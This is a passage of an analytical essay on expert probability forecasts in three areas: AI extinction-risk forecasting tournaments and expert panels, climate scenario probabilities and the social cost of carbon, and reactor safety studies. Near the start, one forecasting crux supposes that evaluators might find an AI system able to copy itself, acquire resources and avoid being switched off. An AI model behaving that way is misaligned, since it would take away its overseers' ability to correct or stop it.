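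At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The institute had chosen people who strongly disagreed, so the result doesn't show how undecided people would respond to the same arguments.

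Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which measures AI time horizons, or a similar body would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Concerned participants said they would worry less if nobody reported this by 2030. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

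A tenfold increase sounds like a lot, but the sceptics hardly expected to move. Before the answer arrives, a person's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, so

0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x,

which makes x, their estimate if nothing happens, about 0.091%. They had a 1% chance of moving up by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of moving down by 0.009. On average that is a movement of less than 0.02 points, when the two sides were about 25 points apart. By the institute's own measure, one of the strongest cruxes would close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

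The two sides would also have changed their estimates in response to different evidence. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The concerned participants cared mainly about whether researchers were learning to control AI, though a war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities, the subjects people argue about most, would not have changed either side's estimates much.

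The most surprising answers concerned longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The institute then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045.

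Many of the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, found their own forecasts worryingly high, though someone who heard only the number would probably conclude that they thought AI was safe. They thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. A critic can explain either starting point without a number, but the institute found how much of the dispute was about timing by comparing numbers for different periods.

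### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
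|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. If the four results had been independent, together they would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But one burst of progress in AI produced all four, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to be wrong four times. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore weaker, perhaps closer to the factor of two to four that each result gives separately.

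The experts' advantage also disappears across all 38 questions, where superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may just have expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

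These results weaken an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor made before the scores came in. They had little confidence in any estimate of AI extinction, but wrote that people who trusted such estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures, since past research had found that domain experts forecast less well. In this tournament, the two groups forecast about equally well. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

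None of this shows whom to believe about extinction. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. Morris had noticed a reason in advance, since experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions. If people expect the same events by 2030 whether or not they fear extinction, seeing those events happen cannot show who is right. The groups did disagree about the AI benchmarks, but a superforecaster can admit being wrong about a mathematics test and still doubt that an AI system could or would kill everyone.

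### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks the same people for forecasts every month. It launched with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan co-authored LEAP's first paper. That is consistent with his criticism, because he and Kapoor object to using extinction forecasts to make policy but think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful.

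For quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, panelists give a low, middle and high value. Murphy and colleagues used these to find that about 49% of the total variation came from individuals being unsure of their own answers and 51% from experts disagreeing with one another. Single best guesses would have shown only the disagreement.

Experts can get very different scores on some of the panel's questions. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and a quarter more than 81%. If AI does so, an expert who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and one who said 81% gets 0.04. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.09 and 0.66.

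The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a year-end forecast that AI nearly reached within three weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

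By repeating questions, the institute can also see people change their minds, which rarely happened in the 2022 tournament. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, against the experts' 2030. Events seem to have changed the superforecasters' minds where the tournament's four months of argument had not, although these questions were about AI's progress and impact, not extinction.

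In the same survey, the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050, but that assumes it arrives before 2100. They gave arrival before 2100 an 80% chance, so their overall chance of it arriving by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one result. It had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled each of three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after a reader and titotal objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The critics did not have to forecast anything about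 2030 to show that the original claim was wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of catastrophe from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022 the AI experts' median for the same kind of event was 12%, with no assumption about progress. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the 2022 experts came heavily from the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, while the panel is larger and includes many economists and policy specialists. The conditional figures are more useful than a single probability, because critics who think rapid progress unlikely can see roughly how much that belief should lower their estimate of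 the risk.

Experts and superforecasters agreed more closely about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The public said 35%. Forecasters can check this prediction, and people may want to prevent such harms whatever they think about extinction.

### Could scoring expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

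Scoring forecasts is a poor way to detect a habit of overstating tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who differ only in that one never goes below 1%. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ask how many forecasts it would take for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

Write ε for the 1% floor. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all questions, and the penalty on those is small. Averaged over all questions, the better forecaster's advantage is about

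- ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score;
- ε³/3, or 0.0000003, under the Brier score.

If the forecasters answer different questions, luck on all the other questions can hide this advantage. For example, scores depend on whether it rained on a day when both forecasters would have said 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score, a measure of that luck, at about 0.1. The number of questions needed to detect the advantage grows with the variance divided by the square of the advantage. Leaving out constant factors, that is 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

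Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, however, and then most of the luck cancels. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, both forecasters report the same figure and get the same score. Under the logarithmic rule, the variance of the difference between their scores is then only about ε²/4, the same as the average advantage. After N questions the better forecaster's expected lead is N × ε²/4, and the typical size of the luck is the square root of that. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead must be z = 1.64 times the luck, so

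N × ε²/4 = z × √(N × ε²/4), which gives N = 4z²/ε² ≈ 108,000.

Under the Brier score the advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N = 3z²/ε², or about 81,000. The two scoring rules now require nearly the same number of questions, though they differed by a factor of ten thousand when the forecasters answered different questions. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events will happen. The exaggerating forecaster's figures imply that eleven will. Most of the score's ability to separate the forecasters comes from this difference between five events and eleven.

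A hundred thousand questions is still far too many, since the 2022 tournament had 172. But nearly all of them would be no help in comparing the forecasters, because they concern events on which the forecasters agree. An organiser who asked only about rare events would need about 1,100. Gross exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster puts 1% on each of 300 unrelated events whose true chances are one in a million. The forecaster expects three of them to happen and gives only a 5% chance that none will, but almost certainly none will.

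Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling the habit "simply empirically undetectable". Researchers could detect it with enough rare events, or with simulated worlds in which the organisers set the true probabilities. Morris says the institute plans to test forecasters in such worlds. This would be useful, since the change from percentages to "1 in X" moved the public's estimates so far. But it would not show how accurate a forecaster is about extinction. Someone might judge lightning strikes and plane crashes perfectly and still be badly wrong about AI, because the evidence is of a different kind.

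Making everyone give a number helped people locate their disagreement. Researchers learned that the two sides differ mostly about timing and trust in theoretical argument, and that superforecasters had been slow to see how fast AI was improving. But the numbers did not bring the sides together, and nobody can yet test whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. Much of the most useful information came from questions other than the probability of extinction, such as what would change a person's mind by 2030 or how the risk depends on the speed of progress. Critics who refuse to give a p(doom) can often still answer those questions.

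## Climate assessment: scenario probabilities and the price of carbon

Climate researchers have faced a similar demand for probabilities since 2000, and governments use their work to plan sea defences and write regulations. Their disputes show what officials and other researchers do when experts decline to give a number.

### Forty futures without odds

Future warming depends partly on physics and partly on how much greenhouse gas people emit. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which described 40 scenarios of emissions up to 2100 and highlighted six. In the scenario called B1, countries share wealth more equally and adopt clean technology, while in A1FI the world grows rich by burning fossil fuels. The report gave no scenario a probability, said that none was the most likely, and advised readers not to build a "best-estimate"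 scenario from the set.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that if experts did not say how likely the scenarios were, other people would guess, with less knowledge and no training in avoiding common biases of judgment. In *Climate Change* (Schneider, 2006), he repeated the argument with a comparison to asteroids. The impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would be an unimaginable catastrophe, but governments can reasonably put other problems first because they know the odds, about one in 100 million per year. He thought politicians needed odds for climate change too, even if experts had little confidence in them.

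Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001), arguing that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Scientists can find the odds of many physical events by observing them repeatedly, but nobody can do that for the choices societies will make about energy and population over a century. A forecast may also change what people choose, as when a warning of high emissions persuades governments to cut them.

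The asteroid comparison doesn't answer this objection, because the figure for asteroids comes from past impacts. Schneider's better argument came from the scenarios themselves. He used to ask lecture audiences whether the egalitarian B1 was more probable than A1FI, and of the thousands of people who raised their hands, no more than half a dozen thought so. This is a crude poll, but it suggests that people can rank some futures without knowing their exact odds. Most of the scenarios' writers had defended calling the six "equally sound", which readers could easily take to mean equally likely.

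### The numbers other people supplied

Fifteen days after Grübler and Nakicenovic's reply, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper did roughly what Schneider had predicted, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. The IPCC had projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 if governments adopted no climate policies, without saying how likely the extremes were. Because the emissions scenarios had no probabilities, Wigley and Raper gave 35 of them equal weight. They combined the scenarios with ranges for uncertain physical quantities and ran a simple climate model 109,375 times. They found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7°C and 4.9°C, and a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

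Equal weights make the odds depend on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC's team happened to write. If the team had written twice as many versions of the fossil-fuel future, high warming would have come out more probable without any new evidence. The team had warned that the distribution of results across its scenarios did not show how likely those results were. Wigley and Raper admitted that their assumption needed more investigation, but a reader who saw only the 90% range would not have known about the assumption.

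Wigley and Raper also had to assign a probability to the range for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC had long put it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C without saying how probable that range was, and they treated it as a 90% range. When the IPCC gave the same range a probability in 2013, it chose "likely", which means at least 66%, so the outsiders had expressed more confidence in the range than the experts eventually did.

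Sometimes, though, policymakers can do without a probability. *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, describes the debate over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Researchers at first assumed, for simplicity, that emissions would stay constant forever, and people often mistook the results for realistic forecasts. Opponents of further limits said more growth was highly unlikely, until production began growing sharply again in 1983. The following year, an international assessment found that constant CFC emissions would do little harm but that growth above about 1% a year would destroy a lot of ozone. This held for a wide range of assumptions about other gases.

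That finding helped persuade long-standing opponents to accept limits on CFC growth, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. They could act without agreeing on the probability that growth would exceed 1%, because they knew roughly where the danger began and could see that production was rising again.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend a similar approach to climate policy, based on the robust decision making described earlier. Once analysts know in which futures a promising strategy fails, they only have to ask how probable those futures would need to be for another strategy to be better. Policymakers then have just a few probabilities to argue about.

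### The highest-emissions scenario

Researchers later argued about how improbable a scenario has to be before they should stop using it. RCP8.5, one of four scenarios that climate modellers adopted in 2011, was named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would produce by 2100. According to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, the scenario's creators meant it as a very high case, with warming of nearly 5°C above pre-industrial levels, but many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual". Someone who thought the four scenarios equally likely would have given it a 25% chance, and someone who took "business as usual" literally would have given it more.

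In *Emissions* (2020), the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked people to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They called it highly unlikely, partly because it would take about a fivefold increase in coal use, and suggested that about 3°C of warming by 2100 was more plausible. They also wanted experts to attach probabilities to scenarios, for much the same reason as Schneider. They gave their own estimate of the warming, but described the likelihood of RCP8.5 in words.

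Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020). Earlier that year, they had pointed out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5. This was weak evidence about 2100, because the four scenarios had barely diverged by 2020. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think that changed much.

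Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was improbable but opposed giving the scenarios probabilities. They pointed to flood defences, which take years to build and can last more than fifty. Sea levels after 2050 are very uncertain, so a city that planned for a single best estimate might have to make expensive changes later. They suggested that the city build what it will need soon, decide in advance which warning signs would lead it to build more, and watch for them. This is a good reason to keep an improbable scenario in the plans, but the city still has to judge whether the scenario is probable enough to be worth the cost.

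Meanwhile, researchers kept producing the missing probabilities. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts to compare ranges of future emissions in pairs. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not think all the ranges equally likely. Venmans and Carr (2022) weighted emissions scenarios to produce a single distribution of future temperatures, so that financial institutions could estimate their possible losses. For *The Social Cost of Carbon*, researchers interviewed experts about future emissions and scored most of them on questions with known answers, so that the combined forecast could give more weight to those who did well.

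Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch climate researcher, co-authored the study by Ho and colleagues and was one of the experts interviewed for it. He also led the team that designed the newest set of climate scenarios, which has no probabilities. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, explain that assigning them would take subjective judgments that researchers do not widely share. His roles in the two projects are consistent, because an expert can have a personal probability, and give it when asked, without believing that the field should publish a shared one.

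Van Vuuren and colleagues require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its chance is not negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest of their seven scenarios to be less likely than those between. They call emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. But they do not say how small a chance counts as negligible, so an engineer designing a sea wall to survive anything with at least a 1-in-1,000 chance cannot tell whether to plan for the warming that RCP8.5 would bring.

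Their judgment of plausibility also assumes that climate change does not affect the economy or the resulting emissions, an assumption that matters most for the hottest scenarios. Central estimates of warming under the new scenarios reach only about 3.5°C. Lower emissions make extreme warming less likely, but the World Climate Research Programme warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

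In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Scientists had pointed out for years that the scenario was never a forecast. If its creators had published even a rough probability in 2011, their defenders could have quoted it, though the president might have made the same claim anyway.

### The IPCC's rules for its authors

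IPCC authors have found a middle course for many of their other findings. Schneider and Richard Moss wrote the first guidance in 2000, with five levels of confidence, each standing for a range of probabilities. "High confidence" meant 67% to 95%. The scale combined how likely something is with how good the evidence is, which Keynes had treated separately. Authors also used the terms inconsistently. A 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, which brings together national science academies, criticised some of them for reporting high confidence in statements with little evidence.

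New guidance that year separated the two ideas. Authors now express confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", according to the evidence and how far experts agree. They express likelihood as a probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0% to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99% to 100%). What they report depends on how much they know:

| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
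| They understand the process poorly or cannot measure it | How much evidence there is and how far experts agree, without a confidence level |
| The direction of a change, or its order of magnitude | Confidence, where possible |
| A range of values | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, normally only with high or very high confidence |
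| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles |

Authors can therefore withhold a probability, but they still have to report what they know. The latest assessment, published in 2021, did this for sea level. It projected a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014. It also reported that a rise of nearly two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand the collapse of ice sheets so poorly. It labelled the higher figure low confidence and gave it no probability.

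Calibrated language can make a refusal to give a probability informative. A port authority can use this information to leave room to raise a wall later, because it knows how large the extreme rise might be and what might cause it. But it doesn't know whether the chance of a two-metre rise is 10% or 0.1%. If building the higher wall now is worthwhile only above 1%, it must find a probability elsewhere or make its own estimate.

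### What a tonne of carbon costs

Regulators who compare costs with benefits face this problem more often, because they add everything up in dollars. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate it, economists model how much the extra tonne would warm the planet each year, how much that warming would reduce economic output, and what those future losses are worth today.

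In 2010 a group of American government agencies averaged the results of three models of climate damage, giving each equal weight. Their central estimate was $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide at a discount rate of 3%, which means that a loss counts for about 3% less for each year it lies in the future. The estimate was $5 at a 5% rate and $35 at 2.5%.

In 2013 the MIT economist Robert Pindyck attacked these models in an article called *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* His answer was "very little". He argued that economists choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, though these inputs have huge effects on the results. A $100 loss a century from now is worth $5.20 today at a 3% discount rate but only $0.76 at 5%, and no measurement of the climate can show which rate is right.

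Pindyck's second target was the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. He said it had no basis in theory or data. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had shown how much can depend on its shape. If T is the warming in degrees, a common type of formula puts the share of output lost at

1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²).

Weitzman added a term, (T/6.081)^6.754, inside the brackets. At 2°C the loss is about 1% with or without it. At 6°C the loss is 8% without the term and 50% with it. Economists have never observed an economy six degrees warmer, so past data cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Pindyck also complained that the models gave no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the social cost.

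In 2013, Robert Pindyck argued that governments should act without waiting for better models. He proposed that experts consider a range of possible catastrophes, give them rough probabilities, and treat cuts in emissions as insurance. Analysts had thought about nuclear war in a similar way during the Cold War. That year he also argued for taxing carbon even though the right price was unknown.

Pindyck later surveyed economists and climate scientists about how likely climate change was to cause very large economic losses and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers varied greatly but implied a social cost of carbon of $200 a tonne or more. The figure fell to $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers. These figures are as subjective as the inputs he had criticised, but the survey made the guesses easier to see.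 His original criticism came a few years earlier and did not depend on these estimates.

John Weyant, an energy modeller at Stanford, defended the models as a way to learn how parts of the problem interact. The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended their use in American regulation but wanted the government to update them regularly. Nicholas Stern, who had led a British government review of the economics of climate change, criticised the models in the same journal issue as Pindyck and argued that they grossly underestimated the risk. Pindyck mainly undercut the models' estimates, while Stern also rebutted them by giving reasons to think the harm was larger.

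### "Certainly not zero"

An American court had already considered how a regulator should treat uncertain harm. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set fuel economy standards for light trucks by comparing costs and benefits in dollars. It assigned no dollar value to cutting carbon emissions because published estimates varied so much. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued along with several states.

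In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the agency's failure to put a dollar value on reducing carbon emissions was arbitrary. The judges accepted that there was a range of possible values, but wrote that the value "is certainly not zero". They noted that the agency had put dollar values on other uncertain benefits, such as reduced congestion and noise. They sent the fuel economy standards back to the agency without choosing a figure themselves.

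The agency had chosen to set standards by adding up costs and benefits in dollars, so leaving out a harm had the same effect as valuing it at zero. This argument is weaker against a critic who isn't calculating a total. Pindyck, for example, could call the $21 figure baseless without implying that carbon did no harm.

After the court first ruled, in late 2007, regulators had to set a figure. NHTSA proposed $7 a tonne in 2008, with a range of $0 to $14, and its parent department later used $2 for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. Because agencies' figures differed, the government formed the group that settled on $21. The first Trump administration cut the figure to between about $1 and $7, mainly by leaving out harm abroad and using higher discount rates. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised it to $190, using the emissions forecasts from the expert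 interviews described earlier.

In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Unleashing American Energy*, that disbanded the interagency group and criticised the social cost of carbon as having a poor basis in empirical science. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it, partly because of uncertainty. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbine pollution, the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone, which it had done for decades. It said that its earlier estimates had implied too much precision. It would continue to report the amounts of pollution.

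Suppose that repealing a rule would save companies $1 billion and add 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $21 a tonne the harm is $210 million, and at $190 it is $1.9 billion. An agency that reports the emissions only in tonnes will show a saving of $1 billion, the same as if it had valued carbon at zero. The value of carbon is uncertain, and official figures went from $1 to $190 a tonne in a few years, but the agency counts the savings even though they are uncertain too.

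An agency that distrusts every estimate can calculate a threshold instead. Circular A-4, the budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends this when important effects have no dollar value. Here, the agency could report that the repeal is worthwhile only if a tonne of carbon does less than $100 of harm. Readers could compare that figure with any estimate they trusted, and the agency would not have to endorse one.

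### How far the comparison goes

The history of climate assessment only partly supports the demand that critics offer their own number. A probability calculation or a sum in dollars needs a number, so someone will supply one or the missing value will count as zero. But researchers and officials could also use ranges, thresholds and explanations of why no estimate was given, and Pindyck's criticism was useful before he had a figure of his own.

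Climate researchers have much better evidence than AI forecasters do. They can check a model against temperature records going back to about 1860, or see whether it reproduces the cooling after a volcanic eruption, but nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe this way. An IPCC author who has little confidence in one estimate can usually rely on others with strong evidence, whereas "low confidence" might apply to almost every step of an argument about AI extinction.

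Emissions forecasts are the closest climate equivalent to AI forecasts, because both depend on what people will choose to do. Yet even emissions are the product of four quantities with long records: population, income per person, energy used per dollar of income, and carbon emitted per unit of energy. Schneider noted that energy use per dollar had been falling by 1 or 2% a year for decades. If the other three factors together grew by 2.5% a year, a 1% annual fall would leave emissions more than four times higher after a century, while a 2% fall would leave them less than 60% higher.

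Even decades of data leave a wide range of possible emissions in 2100. Like an emissions projection, an AI risk estimate multiplies a chain of uncertain factors, but there are no records of how often advanced AI systems pursue harmful goals or overpower human resistance. An AI critic therefore has more reason to refuse an exact probability than Grübler and Nakicenovic did, and can offer less in its place.

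## Reactor accidents and nuclear war

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened at a commercial power plant. They had one advantage over people who forecast AI catastrophe, because a reactor's pumps, valves and switches fail often enough to count. The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hoped to use these counts to show that a meltdown was very unlikely.

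Earlier attempts to estimate the risk had gone badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates from the mid-1960s. One suggested that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, and the other ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission's regulatory staff called both useless. Later, General Electric put the chance that an ordinary disturbance would coincide with a failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, thought this was nonsense. Experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. They could offer a rival figure because shutdown systems had an operating record, which included a case in West Germany where a manufacturing defect had disabled a reactor's relays.

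### From valves to meltdowns

In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead a much larger study. About 60 people worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of reactors in 1975, published the results that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system, tracing the smaller failures that could cause it until it reaches parts whose failure rates engineers know. If either of two rare failures would be enough to cause the next one, the analyst adds their probabilities. If both must happen, the analyst multiplies them, using for the second its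 probability given the first.

One of the study's most important chains began with a power cut. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, because the fuel is radioactive, so it needs cooling water. The core could melt if three things happened:

- the plant lost power from the grid, which had a probability of 0.2 per year;
- the backup feedwater pumps then failed, at 0.00015;
- grid power did not return within about an hour, at 0.2.

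The product is 0.000006 a year, or about one in 170,000.

The middle figure had to be the chance that the pumps would fail during a power cut. With grid power available, the chance of pump failure was only 0.00004. It was higher in a power cut because some of the pumps depended on a diesel generator that two reactors shared, and the generator could then serve only one reactor. Using the figure for normal conditions would have made the chain of events look almost four times less likely than it was.

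Adding up all the chains gave about one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), or a one in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors. The team thought the true probability could be five times higher or lower. Most meltdowns would probably kill nobody, and the executive summary put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in 5 billion a year. It also concluded that fires, dam failures and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

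According to Wellock, officials had expected the study to confirm a figure of about one in a million, but the 1974 draft gave one in 17,000. The study also found that the main dangers were small leaks, human errors and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than the huge pipe break that designers had prepared for. The best argument for making such calculations is that this one taught the engineers something they did not already believe.

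### "5 is too small"

Critics attacked the study's data and methods, and Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw the NRC, told the agency of his misgivings. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study. They reported the following year.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low. They found errors in both directions. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which made meltdowns look too likely. It may also have underestimated how often one cause would disable several systems, which would make meltdowns look too unlikely. But the reviewers were certain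 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. On the claim that the total probability of a meltdown was right to within a factor of five, they wrote that they could not produce a different number in the time available, "but we can, and do, feel that 5 is too small".

The study used two simple models to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. If the rods failed independently, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the chance was one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures involved all three rods, it was one in a million. The study then took the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher. Nothing in the evidence favoured one kind of average over the other, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

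Where better data existed, the reviewers pointed to a better number. In 659 reactor-years of experience, NRC staff had found one case of an emergency shutdown system that would not have worked. If monthly tests left such a fault in place for two weeks on average, the chance that the system would fail when needed was about 0.00006, four to five times the study's figure. Without such data, the reviewers preferred a lower and an upper bound to a single estimate, provided the bounds were close enough together to be useful.

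The reviewers also defended the study against people who objected to any use of subjective probability. They argued that experienced engineers could judge how often familiar equipment failed, much as bettors at a racetrack collectively give quite accurate odds. They were more worried about judgments with no experience behind them, such as the chance that a reactor vessel would burst. They noted that nobody had simply guessed the probability of a meltdown. The engineers judged only individual steps, whereas many people who give a p(doom) judge the whole outcome at once.

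Other researchers soon put numbers on the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the review with earlier work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. It concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error range 13 times too narrow, and that at worst the study could have underestimated the risk by a factor of less than four. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), reported the institute's milder view that the uncertainty was perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so. The industry therefore accepted part of the undercutting objection and added a rebutting one, that reactors were safer than the study had found.

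### Withdrawing a number without replacing it

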